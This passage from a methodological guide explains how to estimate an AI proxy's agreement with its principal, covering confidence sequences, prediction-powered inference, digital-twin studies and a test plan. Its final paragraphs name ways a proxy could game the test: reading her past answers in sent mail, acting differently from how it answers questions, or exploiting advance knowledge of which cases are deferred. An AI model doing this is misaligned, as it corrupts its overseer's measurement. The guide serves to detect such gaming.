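Software companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a web page and watch the results arrive. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) calls ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring them. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which respondents chose at random from pairs of political candidates. They tested for an effect of the candidate's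 region after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, and the ordinary test gave a false positive at some point in about 35% of the surveys.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and calculate the score once. If the principal wants to check the score as answers arrive, the tester can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals recalculated as the sample grows. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance that *every* interval in the series contains it. The principal can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, or carry on past the planned end, as *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) explains. Molitor and colleagues kept false positives below 5% with a method of this kind.

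Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give a version for a fixed list, such as a log of 1,000 decisions:

1. Before seeing any answers, the tester gives a starting probability to every possible number of matches in the log, from 0 to 1,000.
2. After each answer, the tester updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.
3. The tester rules out any number whose probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value or less. The numbers that remain form the current interval.

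The 95% guarantee holds even if the starting probabilities are badly wrong, though the intervals will then be wider. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones, where 61 draws were enough to conclude that green balls were in the majority.

Being free to stop the test at any point makes the interval wider. If the proxy matches the principal in 139 of 164 cases, and the tester fixed the number of cases beforehand, the interval runs from about 80% to 90%. With a confidence sequence that starts by treating all match rates as equally likely, it runs from about 75% to 92%, and narrowing it to ten points would take about 390 answers. A confidence sequence suits a principal who only needs to know whether the proxy meets a minimum match rate. If the minimum is 70% and the proxy keeps matching her in 85% of cases, the whole interval lies above 70%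 after a little over 80 answers.

But stopping early causes problems in a one-month test. She has to replay cases in date order, so if she stops halfway, she never reaches the end of the month. If she works through several random batches instead, a file from the 20th can show her what the proxy did on the 3rd before she judges that case in a later batch. Stopping a deferral test early also leaves out the remaining days. Confidence sequences are more useful if she keeps the proxy for a year and reviews its score every month.

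### Using a model to reduce the principal's work

The principal's answers are the most expensive part of the test, so a tester might collect only some of them and ask a second AI model to predict the rest. Counting those predictions as her answers would be a mistake, even if the model is fairly accurate. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that when an AI judge is right 90% of the time, the score it produces can still be off by ten points in either direction.

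The tester can correct the error with a method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Suppose the second model predicts the principal's choice in all 1,000 decisions, and the proxy's choice matches the prediction in 880 (88%). The principal then decides a random 60 of the cases herself. In those 60, the proxy matches the model's prediction 54 times (90%) but her actual choice only 48 times (80%). The model overstated agreement by ten points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 decisions is 88 − 10 = 78%.

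The correction removes the model's bias on average, but the estimate becomes more precise only if the model's predictions distinguish the proxy's choices that match the principal's from those that don't. Let ρ be the correlation between the predicted matches and the real ones. Even with unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.3, the principal can give at most 9% fewer answers for the same precision. To give half as many, she needs a correlation of at least 0.71.

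In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing digital twins reach such correlations. They took the twins that Toubia and colleagues built from 500 survey questions per person and reconstructed 12 classic experiments, each comparing two groups who saw different versions of a question. Within each group, they measured how well the twins predicted who would answer above or below the group's average.

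The median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, equivalent to adding about 7% more participants. Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that recruited only 90% of the participants they needed. Making up for the missing 10% would require a correlation of about 0.32. At the original studies' sample sizes, using the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 500 attempts for each experiment.

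The twins sometimes reproduced an average effect without predicting which individuals would depart from it. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the difference between the groups was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, but the correlation between people and their twins within the groups was 0.003.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. Wang and colleagues also tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about how American Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. Fuller descriptions of each person helped some models and hurt others.

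These experiments estimated averages across many people, but the principal wants a rate for one person across many decisions. A second model that has read ten years of her email might predict her choices better than a twin built from a survey. But Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that applies here too. In cases with two options, if the second model predicts her choices no better than the proxy does, no unbiased method can reduce the number of answers she must give by more than half. If the second model predicts them much better, she would be better off using it as her proxy.

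### A plan for 12 hours

Suppose the principal has 12 hours for the whole test. As before, she expects 900 routine decisions and 100 high-stakes ones.

| Stage | Work | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before leaving | Set the matching rules, weights and pass marks | – | 1 h |
| Before leaving | Answer scenarios, of which half go to the proxy and half stay sealed | 40 | 2 h |
| While away | Answer 40% of high-stakes decisions | 40 | 3 h 20 min |
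| While away | Answer 2% of routine decisions | 18 | 1 h 30 min |
| After returning | Replay a random sample of the other routine decisions | 42 | 3 h 30 min |
| After returning | Decide the sealed cases that arose, from their files | 8 | 40 min |

The plan uses deferral mainly for high-stakes decisions, because her answer to a deferred case takes effect and so can prevent a mistake as well as test the proxy. She receives about two cases a day. She reviews most of the routine decisions after she returns, since delaying a grocery order to test the proxy is rarely worth the trouble. If some high-stakes decisions are too urgent or confidential to defer, she should replay a sample of those too, and replay fewer routine cases to make room.

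The 18 deferred and 42 replayed cases together form a random sample of 60 routine decisions. If the proxy matches her in about 93% of routine decisions and 70% of high-stakes ones, the margins of error are about 6 and 11 points. Weighting the two groups by their share of the month's decisions gives an overall match rate of about 91%, with a margin of 6 points. A simple random sample of 100 decisions would give a similar overall margin but include only about ten high-stakes cases. The eight sealed cases are too few to give a useful match rate, but they let her compare her own forecasts with what she decides later.

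A good proxy can easily fail a strict pass mark. Suppose the principal will let the proxy handle high-stakes decisions alone next time only if the lower end of the Wilson interval is above 80%. With 40 cases, the proxy has to match her in at least 37. A proxy that matches her in 90 of the 100 high-stakes decisions would pass less than 40% of the time. She can check more cases, accept a lower mark or keep making those decisions herself, but she should choose before she sees the score.

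If the principal can spare only five hours, a replay of 60 random decisions is probably the best use of that time. It includes cases she didn't foresee, delays nothing and withholds no guidance. At 85% agreement, the margin of error is about 9 points. Deferral is better when the absence is long enough for her wishes to change, or when she will hear what the proxy did anyway.

### When the scores disagree

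Suppose that 20 sealed scenarios, each with two options, arise during a longer absence. The proxy matches the principal's sealed predictions in 11 (55%), but when she later decides the same 20 cases from their files, it matches her decisions in 17 (85%). Because the cases are the same, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. If she sides with the proxy in seven of the nine cases where it departed from her predictions, those predictions match her later decisions in only 12 of the 20. The low sealed score then reflects her forecasting more than the proxy's performance.

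She may have forecast badly from short descriptions, or her wishes may have changed while she was away. Measuring her self-consistency over a few days helps distinguish these from ordinary wavering. The relevant score also depends on what she asked for. If she told the proxy to hold her to her resolutions, it is the 55%, because the proxy gave in wherever she would have given in herself.

When the sealed and blinded scores come from different cases, the tester should first compare the kinds of decision in each set. If a principal seals awkward family requests and then replays a log full of newsletters, the same proxy will score low on the sealed cases and high on the blinded ones.

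A high held-out score with a low deferral score is more worrying, because deferral tests the proxy on live decisions. Suppose that under the 12-hour plan the proxy matches the principal in 38 of the 42 replayed routine cases (90%) but only 13 of the 18 deferred ones (72%). The difference is 18 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 41, so the difference could be due to chance. If a larger sample confirms it, one possible explanation is that the principal learned what the proxy did before she replayed the routine cases. Another is that she answered the deferred ones in a hurry. The tester can give her the deferred files again, without her earlier answers. If she now agrees with the proxy much more often, haste or a change of mind is the likely reason. If she still disagrees, the tester should look for signs that she knew the results of the replayed cases.

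If the held-out cases were old decisions or written scenarios, other explanations are more likely. The proxy may have found her past answers in her sent mail, or it may act differently from how it answers questions, as the models did in Pochampally's benchmark. Giving a copy of the proxy the deferred cases as written questions would distinguish between these explanations. If the copy gives her answer but the proxy acted differently at the time, the problem is in how the proxy acts.

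The opposite pattern, a high deferral score with a low replay score, can mean the draw was faulty. The replayed decisions are ones the program didn't select for deferral, so a proxy that knew the selections in advance could produce this result. The tester should confirm that the program recorded every choice before it drew the random number. Hindsight could also have lowered the replay score, or the proxy's messages to the principal while she was away could have raised the deferral score.
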